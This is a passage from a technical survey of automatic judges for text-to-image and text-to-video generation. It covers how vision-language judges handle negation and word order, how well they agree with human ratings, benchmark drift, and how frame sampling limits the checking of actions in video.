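The prompt doesn't settle every question. If the text gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, the agreement score is 0.5 whatever the image shows. DEPICT therefore gives each question a weight equal to the difference between the text's two probabilities:

*w* = |P("yes" from text) − P("no" from text)|

The checklist score is the weighted average of the agreement scores, Σ*wa* / (Σ*w* + 0.001). The small constant prevents division by zero when no questions are usable. TIFA also used answers from the text to identify bad questions, but it discarded those questions instead of giving them less weight.

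DEPICT then averages the checklist score with a whole-prompt score, which it calculates in the same way as VQAScore:

DEPICT = 0.5 × checklist score + 0.5 × whole-prompt score

Suppose there is a second question, "Is there a street?", and "yes" has a probability of 0.98 for both the text and the image. This question's agreement score and weight are both 0.96. The question about the car has a weight of 0.90. The checklist scores are then 0.93 for the empty street and 0.54 for the street with a car. If the two images' whole-prompt scores are 0.90 and 0.10, their final scores are 0.92 and 0.32.

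The street with a car still gets 0.54 on the checklist because it meets one of the two requirements. The agreement rule corrects the direction of the answer, but other correct answers can still reduce a failure's effect on the score.

### A parallel with the laboratory models

The agreement rule resembles the models psychologists proposed for the star-and-plus task. This parallel is an interpretation that neither the laboratory studies nor the work on judges tested.

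When the answers are certain, the rule simply checks whether two truth values are equal:

| Case | Prompt and image | Answer from text | Answer from image | Agreement rule | Fixed-yes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | "a street with cars", cars | yes | yes | pass | pass |
| False affirmative | "a street with cars", no cars | yes | no | fail | fail |
| True negative | "a street with no cars", no cars | no | no | pass | fail |
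| False negative | "a street with no cars", cars | no | yes | fail | pass |

In Clark and Chase's model, a true negative sentence also ends in "true" because two mismatches reverse the truth index twice. The fixed-yes rule is like a person who checks the affirmative core ("there are cars") but never reverses the answer, so it gets both affirmative cases right and both negative cases wrong.

The logical resemblance doesn't show that a vision-language model processes a sentence as a person does. People usually take longer to verify a true negative than a true affirmative, while the agreement formula uses the same calculation in all four cases. People can also check in one step by looking directly for an empty street.

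### How well DEPICT works

Ramos and colleagues tested the scoring rules on NegBench, in which a judge has to choose the correct caption for a photograph from four options, some with negations. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. On the same questions, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B chose correctly 19% of the time under the fixed-yes rule, 66% when only a shared "yes" counted, and 88% under the agreement rule.

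These figures include photographs whose correct caption has no negation. When the correct caption was purely negative, the fixed-yes rule was right 2.6% of the time and the agreement rule 87.0%. Random guessing would have done far better than the fixed-yes rule, so its errors in interpreting the model's answers were systematic.

The method depends on getting the right answer from the text. Ramos and colleagues checked this on captions with negations, where they could work out what should be present or absent, and found that the text-based answers were correct 97.6% of the time.

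They also compared the scores with people's ratings of generated images from GenAI-Bench, TIFA160 and RichHF, using rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the people put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. All the methods in this table use Qwen3.5-27B. The fixed-yes row is Soft-TIFA with an arithmetic mean, as Ramos and colleagues applied it to DEPICT's questions, so it isn't a test of Soft-TIFA on GenEval 2's own questions.

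| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | NegBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 34.7% |
| Fixed-yes rule | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7% |
| Agreement rule alone | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 88.3% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 86.9% |

VQAScore already handled most of the negations because its question contains them. The agreement rule did much better than other checklists, but only a few percentage points better than a question about the whole prompt. On RichHF, the agreement rule alone did slightly worse than the fixed-yes rule.

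DEPICT had the highest correlation on all three sets, but its lead over the best existing method was statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench. The merge helps because the two scores make different mistakes. The two scores ranked 19% of the image pairs in GenAI-Bench in opposite orders, and on those pairs the merged score matched people's ranking 60% of the time, compared with 53% for the whole-prompt score and 47% for the checklist. Merging VQAScore with the fixed-yes checklist instead reduced accuracy on NegBench to 62.2%, well below the accuracy of VQAScore alone.

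Negation is rare in most test prompts, which may be why the fixed-yes rule lasted so long. Only about 3% of the questions for GenAI-Bench had "no" as the expected answer. But on the benchmark's prompts with negation, the rule's correlation with people's ratings was 0.06, compared with 0.53 for VQAScore and 0.60 for DEPICT.

DEPICT's advantage does not depend on one vision-language model. Across eleven models and five tests, it was ahead of the best of the three existing methods in 43 of 55 comparisons, though only 23 of those leads were statistically significant. It did significantly worse only once, on GenAI-Bench with a version of Gemma 4 that has no separate image encoder.

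Some judges are trained further on people's ratings or on another model's answers. The strongest of these in the comparison, DynEval, uses the smaller model Qwen3-VL-4B. Using the same model, DEPICT did better than DynEval on GenAI-Bench (0.630 to 0.595) and RichHF (0.607 to 0.546), but much worse on TIFA160 (0.691 to 0.802).

The weights made little difference. They raised the agreement rule's correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.668 to 0.671, and DEPICT's average gain across all the models and tests was about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. The extra questions take time. DEPICT needed 0.49 seconds per image on GenAI-Bench, compared with 0.36 for the fixed-yes checklist and 0.10 for VQAScore. Most of that time goes into writing the questions, which a developer needs to do only once per prompt, even when scoring many images.

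### Where the agreement rule falls short

Checklists are still weak when the meaning depends on word order. Winoground tests this with sets of two images and two captions, where the captions contain the same words in different orders and a judge has to match both to the right images. The agreement rule alone got 65.8% of these sets right, compared with 75.5% for VQAScore and 74.5% for DEPICT. Letting the model reason before answering raised DEPICT to 80.0%. But reasoning also pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1, which produced ties between images and lowered the scores' correlation with people's ratings on a sample from GenAI-Bench.

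DEPICT has no dependency graph. Ramos and colleagues consider one unnecessary because their questions come directly from the full prompt, but an image can still get undeserved credit when an object is absent. For example, an image with no bench might be checked against the prompt "a non-wooden bench". The expected answer to "Is there a bench?" is "yes", but the model answers "no", so the image fails that question. The expected answer to "Is the bench wooden?" is "no", so the image passes if the model answers "no" because there is no bench. Adding Cho and colleagues' rule wouldn't help, because it also sets the second answer to "no". Under the fixed-yes rule, "no" and "failed" mean the same thing, but under the agreement rule a judge has to mark the dependent question as failed directly.

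The rule also can't correct the model's mistakes in reading the image. In one of Ramos and colleagues' examples, the correct caption says that a bottle is not shown. The model correctly derived "no bottle" from the text, but it gave a probability of about 0.7 that the photograph contained a bottle. DEPICT ranked the correct caption third of four. The whole-prompt score couldn't compensate because it came from the same model and contained the same mistake.

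Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that using one model for both answers also risks repeating the same error. For example, a model that strongly associates kitchens with stoves might answer "yes" when asked about a stove, first from a prompt that doesn't mention one and then from an image that doesn't show one. The answers would agree, so the image would get a high score. Using a different model for each answer could make such shared errors less likely, but developers would have to run two models.

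## Automatic judges compared with human answers

When a judge uses the same model to interpret the prompt and the image, its answers can be consistent but wrong. To find such errors, researchers compare the judge's answers with people's. Some write puzzles whose answers depend on a single feature of language, such as word order or the word "not". Others have people label generated images and count how often the judge gives the same label.

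### Puzzles about word order and negation

Thrush and colleagues designed Winoground, the test of word order, in 2022. It has 400 examples, according to Vatsa and colleagues. In one, a model must match two images to the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four pairings of image and caption. On the strictest measure, it gets the example right only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would meet this condition one time in six.

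In the original study, people got 85.5% of the examples right and no model did better than chance. Models have since closed most of the gap. In Ramos and colleagues' 2026 comparison, DEPICT reached 80.0% when its model reasoned before answering. With 400 examples, that score is uncertain by about four points either way.

A high score on Winoground doesn't guarantee good pass/fail decisions. A model might give the right caption a score of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90. Winoground counts that as correct because the right caption scored higher, but a judge with a pass mark of 0.5 would accept both captions.

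NegBench, published by Alhamoud and colleagues in 2025, tests whether models understand negation, much as Winoground tests whether they understand word order. Vatsa and colleagues report that it has 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice part, some captions say that objects are present, some say that objects are absent, and some do both ("a kitchen with a stove but no kettle"). A model that only notices which objects a caption mentions can't pick the right one, because a caption that says there is no kettle still mentions a kettle. Elfatairy and colleagues cite the original finding that models of the CLIP family performed near chance on negated captions. The best judges now do much better, with DEPICT's agreement rule choosing correctly 88% of the time.

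Both tests use carefully chosen captions, and the wrong options differ from the right one in a known way. Errors in generated images are less systematic, so researchers also need labels for those images.

### Agreement beyond chance

For *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy and colleagues collected three sets of labels for each of 600 generated images. An image passed only if a majority of annotators found every required object and statement correct. 34.3% of the images passed, so a judge that rejected every image would agree with the annotators on 65.7% of them.

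Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement. Let *p*ₒ be the share of images on which the judge and the annotators agree. Let *p*ₑ be the share on which they would agree if each accepted the same number of images as before but picked them at random. Then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Elfatairy and colleagues' own judge, which uses object detectors, accepted 221 of the 600 images, while the annotators accepted 206. Both accepted 175 images and rejected 348, so they agreed on 87.2%. They would have agreed on 54.1% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.872 − 0.541) / (1 − 0.541), or 0.72. Elfatairy and colleagues multiply kappa by 100 to get 72.

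Correcting for chance agreement matters most for weak judges. The older vision-language model mPLUG rejected 91% of images, which gave it 68.8% agreement with the annotators but a kappa of only 16.

### One requirement, three ways to ask

NegT2IBench has 4,800 prompts about colour, material, direction, proximity, relative size and depth. Each contains up to two affirmative statements and up to two negated ones. The prompts come in matched forms, such as "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a non-red cup", or "the backpack is above the parking meter" and "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Prompts with the same number of statements in the same category name the same number of objects, so researchers can switch a statement between affirmative and negated without adding objects to the scene.

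Elfatairy and colleagues asked eight vision-language judges about the requirements in three ways. The first was a single question about the whole prompt. The second used the questions the annotators had answered, such as "Is the bench wooden?" when the prompt asked for a non-wooden bench. The third used the same questions but reworded those about negated requirements, so this example became "Is the bench non-wooden?" and the right answer changed from "no" to "yes". The table gives each judge's kappa.

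| Judge | Whole prompt | Separate questions, affirmative wording | Separate questions, negative wording | Change due to negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 | −15.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 | −16.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 | −18.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 25.2 | 59.7 | 41.8 | −17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 52.8 | 44.3 | −8.5 |
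| VQAScore | 33.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 | −1.3 |
| mPLUG | 7.9 | 16.0 | 10.1 | −5.9 |

Every judge did better with separate questions than with one question about the whole prompt. Ramos and colleagues found that whole-prompt scores often beat checklists. The results may differ partly because Elfatairy and colleagues' annotators had answered the same separate questions as the judges, so the labels came from a checklist. Elfatairy and colleagues also required a strict pass or fail, whereas Ramos and colleagues mostly looked at how well scores ranked the images.

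Every judge's agreement with human answers also fell, by 1.3 to 18.8 points, when the negated requirements were worded negatively. Only the wording changed, so it must have caused the drop. InternVL3.5-38B lost almost as much agreement as the version with 8 billion parameters.

Elfatairy and colleagues' detector-based judge avoids the problem because it doesn't use questions. It locates each object, checks its colour or measures its position, and compares the result with the requirement. For "a non-red cup", it first checks for a cup. Its kappa of 72.0 was higher than that of every other judge except Qwen3-VL-32B with affirmative questions. The researchers had set some of its thresholds using 140 of the same 600 images, which could have inflated its kappa. But its kappa on those 140 was 73.2, barely above the overall figure, so the effect was probably small.

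#### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

A judge that handles negation correctly would give opposite answers to "Is the bench wooden?" and "Is the bench non-wooden?". Qwen3-VL-32B reversed its answer for 77.5% of the negated statements, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%. The next table shows how often three of the judges were right, both for images where the annotators had found the forbidden feature and for images where they had not.

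| Judge | Wording | Right when the feature was absent | Right when the feature was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | affirmative | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | negative | 85.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | affirmative | 70.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | negative | 91.4% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | affirmative | 92.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | negative | 26.4% | 95.6% |

With negative wording, Qwen3-VL-8B tended to answer "yes" whatever the image showed. It passed nearly two-thirds of the images that contained what the prompt had forbidden. If it had overlooked "non-", it would have answered "no" for metal benches, but it correctly answered "yes" for most of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often answered "no" to both wordings.

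The overall kappa doesn't show whether a judge leans towards "no" or "yes", though the consequences differ. A judge that leans towards "no" makes a generator look worse than it is, and the generator's developers may look for a fault that isn't there. If the judge leans towards "yes", it misses violations that the question was meant to catch.

#### What the annotators were asked

Elfatairy and colleagues showed annotators only affirmative wording, which people also found easier in the laboratory experiments. If they had also asked people "Is the bench non-wooden?", human agreement would probably have dropped somewhat too. The drop of up to 18.8 points is therefore a difference between two wordings for the same judge, and it doesn't show that judges handle negative questions worse than people do.

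Affirmative wording made the labels more reliable, but the annotators still disagreed more about negated requirements. All three gave the same answer for 70.2% of negated requirements, compared with 88.3% of affirmative ones. Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that negation is harder for people too.

That conclusion is tentative because the question itself contained no "not", although the full prompt was on the screen and may have confused some people. The two groups of questions also differed in content. The affirmative group included all the questions about whether an object was present, and it is usually easier to tell whether a picture contains a fork than whether a backpack is to the left of the fork. A fairer comparison would be between negated relations and affirmative relations only.

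### When the annotators disagree

Elfatairy and colleagues measured how well people agree by comparing each annotator's verdicts on the images with those of the other two. The average kappa was 65.6. Their detector-based judge and the four best vision-language judges (with affirmative questions) all scored higher.

The researchers compared those judges with the majority answer of three annotators, but compared each annotator with only the other two. Combining three people's answers removes more individual mistakes, so the judges had a more consistent answer to match. The result therefore does not show that they are more reliable than a person.

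A majority answer can also hide real disagreement. Suppose half of all people would call a certain position "left of the car" and half would not. Three annotators chosen at random will still produce a majority, which will be two to one in three cases out of four, and another three annotators might well reverse it. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 has described this split accurately, but when it is scored against the majority answer, it can only be marked right or wrong.

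Disagreement varied with the kind of requirement. The table below uses Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It is the share of image pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. These figures are also multiplied by 100. People's scores are the share of an image's requirements that they judged correct.

| Requirement | Qwen3-VL-32B, whole prompt | Qwen3-VL-32B, separate questions | Detector-based judge | One annotator against the others |
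|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69.7 | 83.2 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| Material | 58.9 | 69.7 | 78.5 | 81.4 |
| Relative size | 47.2 | 57.3 | 72.3 | 78.8 |
| Depth | 39.9 | 63.7 | 54.4 | 66.5 |
| Direction | 47.9 | 61.7 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| Proximity | 38.2 | 53.2 | 60.0 | 64.3 |

Each row covers only 100 images, so each figure is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. Still, the rows for direction and relative size suggest different problems. On direction, Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with the annotators nearly as often as they agreed with one another. The annotators often disagreed, possibly because "left" and "above" have no sharp boundaries, so a better judge could not score much higher. On relative size, people agreed with one another far more than the model agreed with them, so the problem was probably the model.

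The detector-based judge resolves some ambiguities with fixed rules. It always takes "left" to mean the left of the picture, even when an object has a left side of its own. It compares sizes as they appear in the image, so a cup close to the camera can be "bigger than" a distant bus. An annotator who compares the real sizes of cups and buses will disagree with the judge, though neither has misread the image.

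### Similarity and reward scores

Elfatairy and colleagues tested six widely used scores that don't involve answering questions. Three measure the similarity between an image and its prompt, and three come from reward models trained on people's preferences. All six ranked the 600 images poorly. PickScore, a reward model, did best, with a tau of 27.7, and CLIPScore got 13.1. Qwen3-VL-32B with separate questions reached 63.3.

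The difference between affirmative and negated prompts was especially large. Here are the results of five of the scores for prompts with a single statement:

| Score | One affirmative statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 38.5 | −1.3 |
| NegationCLIP | 29.4 | 2.9 |
| ImageReward | 20.5 | −11.1 |
| PickScore | 49.1 | −1.9 |
| HPSv2 | 38.3 | 20.7 |

The sixth, a similarity score called BLIPScore, fell to −22.2 on the negated prompts. Each column covers only 90 images, so the values are rough, but five of the six scores were close to useless or worse once the prompt contained a negation. NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, did hardly better than the original. The scores probably failed because an image of a red cup matches most of the text "a non-red cup", including the word "red".

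### What the generators drew

Elfatairy and colleagues then used their detector-based judge on 211,200 images from eleven generator set-ups. Nine of the eleven did worse with one negated statement than with one affirmative statement. FLUX.2-klein-9B fell from 72.8% to 29.0%, while Janus-Pro-7B hardly changed (55.2% and 54.8%).

The judge marked 280,067 statements as failed. In 41.5% of them, the image showed what the prompt had forbidden. In another 25.9%, the image lacked a colour, material or relation the prompt had asked for, and most of the rest involved missing or extra objects. These verdicts come from detectors rather than people, so they include any errors the detectors made.

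Colour prompts give the clearest evidence that naming something makes a generator draw it. Accuracy fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". A generator that ignored the colour word would usually get "a non-red cup" right, since most cups aren't red.

The results for depth are harder to interpret. Accuracy was slightly higher for negated statements (44.0%) than for affirmative ones (41.7%), but the judge treats two objects at similar depths as undecided. An undecided case fails "the horse is in front of the bench" and passes "the horse is not in front of the bench". More than half of the successful negated depth statements passed this way. Many of those verdicts may be correct, but they are weak evidence that the generator followed the negation.

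### Making the judge locate its evidence

Vision-language models have difficulty with counting and fine spatial judgments when they have to answer immediately. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has the judge mark the relevant parts of the image before answering. Its 801 prompts include one for 23 dice that add up to 131 and one for a compass whose needle points towards the setting sun.

For the dice, the judge draws a box around each one and records the number on its face. For the compass, it extends the line of the needle and outlines the sun. A vision-language model checks whether the marks are in the right place, and the system tries again if they are not. An ordinary program, rather than the model, then counts the boxes, adds up the numbers or tests whether the line meets the sun.

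To test the method, the researchers collected answers from 41 people on 365 questions, with three people answering each question. On 117 questions that needed this kind of evidence, the judge matched the majority's answer 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% of the time when it marked the image first.

The default judge agreed with people on 95.3% of the 365 questions. Hu, Bell and Zheng also tried three vision-language models as the judge, and each pair of models agreed on at least 96.7% of the questions. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes.

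The method needs an average of 59.5 model readings per image, and it drops a task if it can't place the marks after several attempts. This happens when objects are tiny, overlap or blend into the background. It happens much more often with weaker generators, so different generators are scored on different sets of tasks. The high agreement applies only to questions the judge could answer, and a person might have had no trouble with some of the ones it dropped.

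### Correlation across many sets of ratings

A judge can agree well with people on one set of images and poorly on another. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human ratings on seven sets. The table shows rank correlations for five of these sets.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench | TIFA | RichHF | GenEval | T2I-Eval-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
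| ImageReward | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| PickScore | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| VQAScore | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GenEval 2's judge | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| DynEval-4B | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

ImageReward's correlation ranges from 0.13 to 0.62, so a developer who tested it only on TIFA's images would greatly overestimate how well it agrees with people. Correlation also depends on the underlying vision-language model. Ramos and colleagues obtained 0.70 for VQAScore on GenAI-Bench with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 0.55 here.

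DynEval-4B did well without being trained on human labels. Marjit and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, write questions about images and score the answers, then trained the small model on 250,000 of these examples. Its final score gives equal weight to faithfulness and visual quality. That may help it predict ratings from people who mix the two, but it also means that high visual quality can make up for a missing object. The paper reports results on eleven sets, but only seven have human annotations and can be used to measure agreement with people.

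In *UniGenBench++*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained a judge on a larger model's answers. Their test has 600 prompts, each with short and long versions in both English and Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether an image meets each of up to ten requirements per prompt and explains why. The researchers collected about 375,000 of its evaluations and used 300,000 to train a judge that people can run on their own computers. A judge trained this way can repeat the larger model's mistakes, and comparing the two models' answers won't reveal them.

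Wang, Li and colleagues report that their automatic judges' rankings of generators closely match people's rankings. But rankings can match even when a judge makes consistent mistakes. For example, a judge that wrongly failed every image with a negated requirement would lower every generator's score but might not change their order.

The UniGenBench++ leaderboard gives the generator Nano Banana Pro a score of 94.04, with an interval from 93.59 to 94.49. The interval shows how much the score would vary with a different selection of prompts, but it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. If the judge were wrong on 5% of requirements, always in the same direction, the score would be off by five points.

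#### Rare constructions

An average can also hide a complete failure on a rare type of question. In Ramos and colleagues' checklists for GenAI-Bench, 3% of the questions have "no" as the expected answer. A judge that got all of those wrong and 95% of the others right would still have an overall accuracy of 92%.

UniGenBench++ includes negation in its "grammar" category, alongside pronouns and consistency between objects. The ten best generators in one of its analyses averaged 81.8% on grammar and 97.7% on style. The grammar score doesn't isolate negation, and it depends on Gemini interpreting negations correctly. The only direct way to check this is a separate comparison with human answers for each construction, like the one in NegT2IBench.

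### How GenEval drifted

A judge's agreement with people can also decline over time, even if the judge doesn't change. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. Researchers check a judge on images from the generators available at the time, but later generators produce images with different styles, layouts and mistakes.

GenEval's top scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent generators, according to Hu, Bell and Zheng, which leaves little room to tell good generators apart. Its errors also matter more now, because when most images are correct, a large share of the remaining failures can be mistakes by GenEval's detector. The gap of nearly 18 points between GenEval and people on Gemini's images suggests this. Marjit and colleagues give examples in which the detector misjudges images in artistic styles that were rare or absent in its training data.

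Replacing the detector can help. In a small test on 140 images, Elfatairy and colleagues swapped Mask R-CNN, an older detector, for the newer RF-DETR and kept their other rules the same. Kappa rose from 65.4 to 73.2. The new detector could also become less accurate on a later generation of images, so someone would have to keep collecting human labels.

GenEval 2 uses 800 new prompts with three to ten atoms each and replaces the detector with Soft-TIFA's questions to a vision-language model. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) used it to test the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B. They estimated that 79% of atoms were correct, but that only 34% of prompts were correct as a whole. The whole-prompt estimate fell from 63% for prompts with three atoms to 17% for prompts with ten. The estimated share of correct atoms was 96% for objects, 58% for counts and 38% for verbs. The generator therefore has plenty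 of room to score higher on GenEval 2, although the benchmark's judge could drift too.

#### Do people see the improvement?

EPIC checks each requirement with detectors and other tools, then edits the image or generates a new one until every requirement passes. It raised the whole-prompt score on GenEval 2 from 34% to 71%. Mun and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to audit 1,000 of the tools' decisions without showing it those decisions. The auditor also passed 91.7% of the requirements that the tools had passed. But the tools had passed only 61.8% of the requirements that the auditor passed, and only 36.7% of those about actions and who was doing what to whom.

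The tools therefore seem to reject many correct images, much as GenEval's detector does. The auditor is a vision-language model with its own weaknesses, so people can use its verdicts to find doubtful cases but not to settle them.

Mun and colleagues also showed people 800 pairs of images for prompts from DrawBench, an older test. Each pair compared an image from EPIC with one from another method, and three people chose which matched the prompt better. On the same set of prompts, the average VQAScore was 0.896 with EPIC and 0.856 when generating a single image. People showed no statistically significant preference for EPIC over any of the four alternatives, either for faithfulness or visual quality.

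DrawBench's prompts include fewer counts and positions than GenEval 2's, and EPIC's program captured all the requirements in only 73.5% of DrawBench prompts, compared with 97.6% of GenEval 2 prompts. The human judgments therefore don't refute the large gain on GenEval 2, but they do show that an automatic score can rise by four points without people noticing a reliable difference in the images.

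## Checking video: actions, order and change

A photograph can show a man with his hand on the lid of a box, but not whether he is opening it, closing it or just resting his hand there. Someone checking a video against its description has to judge actions as well as objects, and keep track of when things happen. People recognise actions very quickly, though they sometimes remember moments that the video never showed.

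### Recognising an action at a glance

People can often tell from a brief look at a photograph who is doing what to whom. *Thematic roles* (Rissman and Majid, 2019) describes a 2013 experiment in which Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell showed people scenes, such as a girl pushing a boy, for 37 or 73 milliseconds. People answered questions such as "is the boy performing the action?" and did better than chance even after 37 milliseconds. Posture probably helped them, because the person acting usually faces the other one with an arm or leg stretched out.

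People need slightly longer to recognise a specific action than a general one. In *Actions at a glance*, Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people photographs for 33 to 500 milliseconds and asked them to write down everything they had seen. Ten others rated the descriptions. People needed about 60 milliseconds to recognise an action in general terms, such as "working", 68 for an object, 84 for the setting and about 100 for a specific action, such as "doing pottery". But in a 2007 study by Dobel and colleagues, which Reger and colleagues cite, people shown line drawings of complex scenes identified the action only 19% of the time after 100 milliseconds and 46% after 300.

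Chen and Trueswell, in *Searching for Events*, measured how soon people can compare an action with a sentence. Participants heard a sentence such as "The red person is kicking the blue person" and clicked on whichever of two photographs matched it. When the photographs appeared just as the verb began, people were looking at the right one more often than chance within 400 to 500 milliseconds. Since the eyes take about 100 milliseconds to respond, people could probably start using what they saw after 300 to 400 milliseconds.

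Researchers still disagree about whether people see the roles in an action directly or infer them. *Are Abstract Relational Roles Encoded Visually?* (Petrov and Du, 2024) describes a 2018 study in which people only had to say which side of a photograph a person in a red shirt was on. Participants were 6 milliseconds slower when that person had switched from acting to being acted on since the previous photograph. The effect is very small, but it suggests that they had registered the role without being asked.

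Petrov and Du's animations show why a still picture isn't always enough. In some, one animal pushed another. In others, the two animals rocked back and forth without touching. Both kinds ended on the same frame, so nobody could have told from that frame alone which animal had pushed the other, or whether there had been a push.

### Dividing a video into events

People describe a continuous stream of movement as a series of separate events. Zacks, Speer and colleagues (2007) propose in *Event Perception* that viewers constantly predict what will happen next and perceive a new event when their predictions fail. Someone watching a man scrape plates can easily predict that he will scrape another. After the last plate, his next action is harder to predict, and the viewer perceives the start of a new event.

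The number of events people count in a video depends on how finely they divide it. In a test of *IBES*, a tool for creating instructions from videos, people divided one video into an average of 4.6 events when asked for large units and 12.0 when asked for small ones, and another video into 6.1 and 18.1. A prompt that asks for "three actions" is therefore hard to check unless it names the actions.

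People agree fairly well on where to divide a simple action. In *Dissociating low-level visual features from high-level event structure in action segmentation* (Sun and McDougle, 2025), 98 people split short animations of a moving figure into two steps. On average, 40% chose the most popular frame or one next to it. For kicking a ball, the division came between planting one foot and swinging the other.

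Other participants then looked for small changes in the same actions. They watched a series of frames and said whether the last one differed from the one before. They were right 57.6% of the time at the boundary between the two steps, compared with 70.8% before it and 77.9% after it. Chance was 50%. Brief pauses were also harder to notice at the boundary. Both experiments were small, with 19 and 15 people in the analyses, but nearly everyone showed the effect. A person rating a generated video may therefore be least likely to notice a small fault when one movement turns into the next.

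### Moments people add or miss

Viewers can also remember an event that they didn't see. Strickland and Keil (2011), in *Event completion*, made videos of actions such as kicking a ball and cut out the moment of contact, which lasted about 0.38 seconds on average. Some people saw the ball fly away after the cut, while others saw something irrelevant, such as a person walking. Everyone then looked at still pictures and said which had been in the video.

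When the ball flew away, people said they had seen the missing moment of contact 74% of the time, compared with 51% when it didn't. In a second experiment with new videos, the figures were 55% and 28%. Showing the parts of the video out of order also reduced these errors, even though the video still showed the ball flying. People in the different groups were about equally good at rejecting other pictures that hadn't been in the video, so those who saw the ball fly weren't just more inclined to say "yes". The false memories were common even when the picture appeared about one second after the video ended.

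A video generator might produce a ball that flies off before the foot reaches it. A rater who watches once could easily remember seeing a kick, so it is better to replay that part before answering. Viewers can also miss large changes, such as one actor replacing another across a cut, so it is worth rewatching the video to check a description like "the same man throughout".

### What a video description adds

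To decide whether a video matches the prompt "a man taps a box twice before he closes it, and never looks at the camera", a checker has to find the man and the box, as in an image, and also check four claims about time.

- Order: the taps come before the closing. If the man never closes the box, there is no order to check.
- Repetition: there are two taps. The checker has to decide where one tap ends and the next begins, and keep watching in case there is a third.
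- Completion: the lid ends up shut. "He is closing the box" is true while the lid is still moving, even if he stops halfway, but "he closes the box" is not true until it shuts.
- The whole clip: the man doesn't look at the camera at any point.

Claims with "never" or "throughout" cover every moment of a video, just as claims with "no" or "all" cover every object. One exception refutes them, and confirming them requires checking the whole video. A person who looks away for half a second can miss an exception and get the claim wrong, and an automatic judge may skip much more of the video than that.

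### How a video reaches a judge

Developers usually give a vision-language model a video as a series of still frames. A program takes frames at a fixed rate, such as one per second, or takes a fixed number spaced evenly across the video. The model receives the question and the frames in order, often with timestamps. More frames take more computation, so developers have a reason to limit the number.

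Suppose an event lasts *d* seconds, the program takes *r* frames per second, and the event is equally likely to start at any point between two frames. The chance that at least one frame shows the event is:

P(caught) = *d* × *r*, up to a maximum of 1

A tap that lasts 0.3 seconds therefore has a 30% chance of appearing in any frame at one frame per second.

| Sampling | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a 0.3-second event |
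|---|---|---|
| 1 frame per second | 1 second | 30% |
| 2 frames per second | 0.5 seconds | 60% |
| 4 frames per second | 0.25 seconds | 100% |
| 8 frames from a 5-second video | 0.625 seconds | 48% |
| 32 frames from a 60-second video | 1.875 seconds | 16% |

Two taps are harder to catch. If the second tap starts half a second after the first, a program that takes one frame per second can never catch both. It catches one 60% of the time and neither 40% of the time. If the second starts exactly one second after the first, the program catches both 30% of the time and neither 70% of the time. In these cases, a judge that answers "yes" to "Does he tap the box twice?" is often guessing.

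A single frame of the tap may not be enough, because a hand touching a box could be tapping it or resting on it. Two frames would show the movement, but at four frames per second, only 20% of 0.3-second taps appear in two frames. Getting two frames of every such tap would take about seven frames per second.

The effect of missing an event depends on whether the description requires or forbids it. If the judge misses the required taps, it may reject a video that matches. If it misses a forbidden glance at the camera, it will probably pass a video that breaks the rule. At one frame per second, a 0.3-second glance falls between frames 70% of the time. Whether an action was completed is easier to check, because the result stays visible. If the lid is open in one frame and shut in the next, the man has probably closed it, even though no frame shows him doing so.

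Such inferences can go wrong in the same way as people's memories. Sampling one frame per second would have about a 62% chance of missing a moment as long as the ones Strickland and Keil removed. A judge given frames of a foot near a ball and then the ball in the air may well report a kick, whether or not the foot touched the ball.

### Testing judges on time and order

#### Pairs of videos

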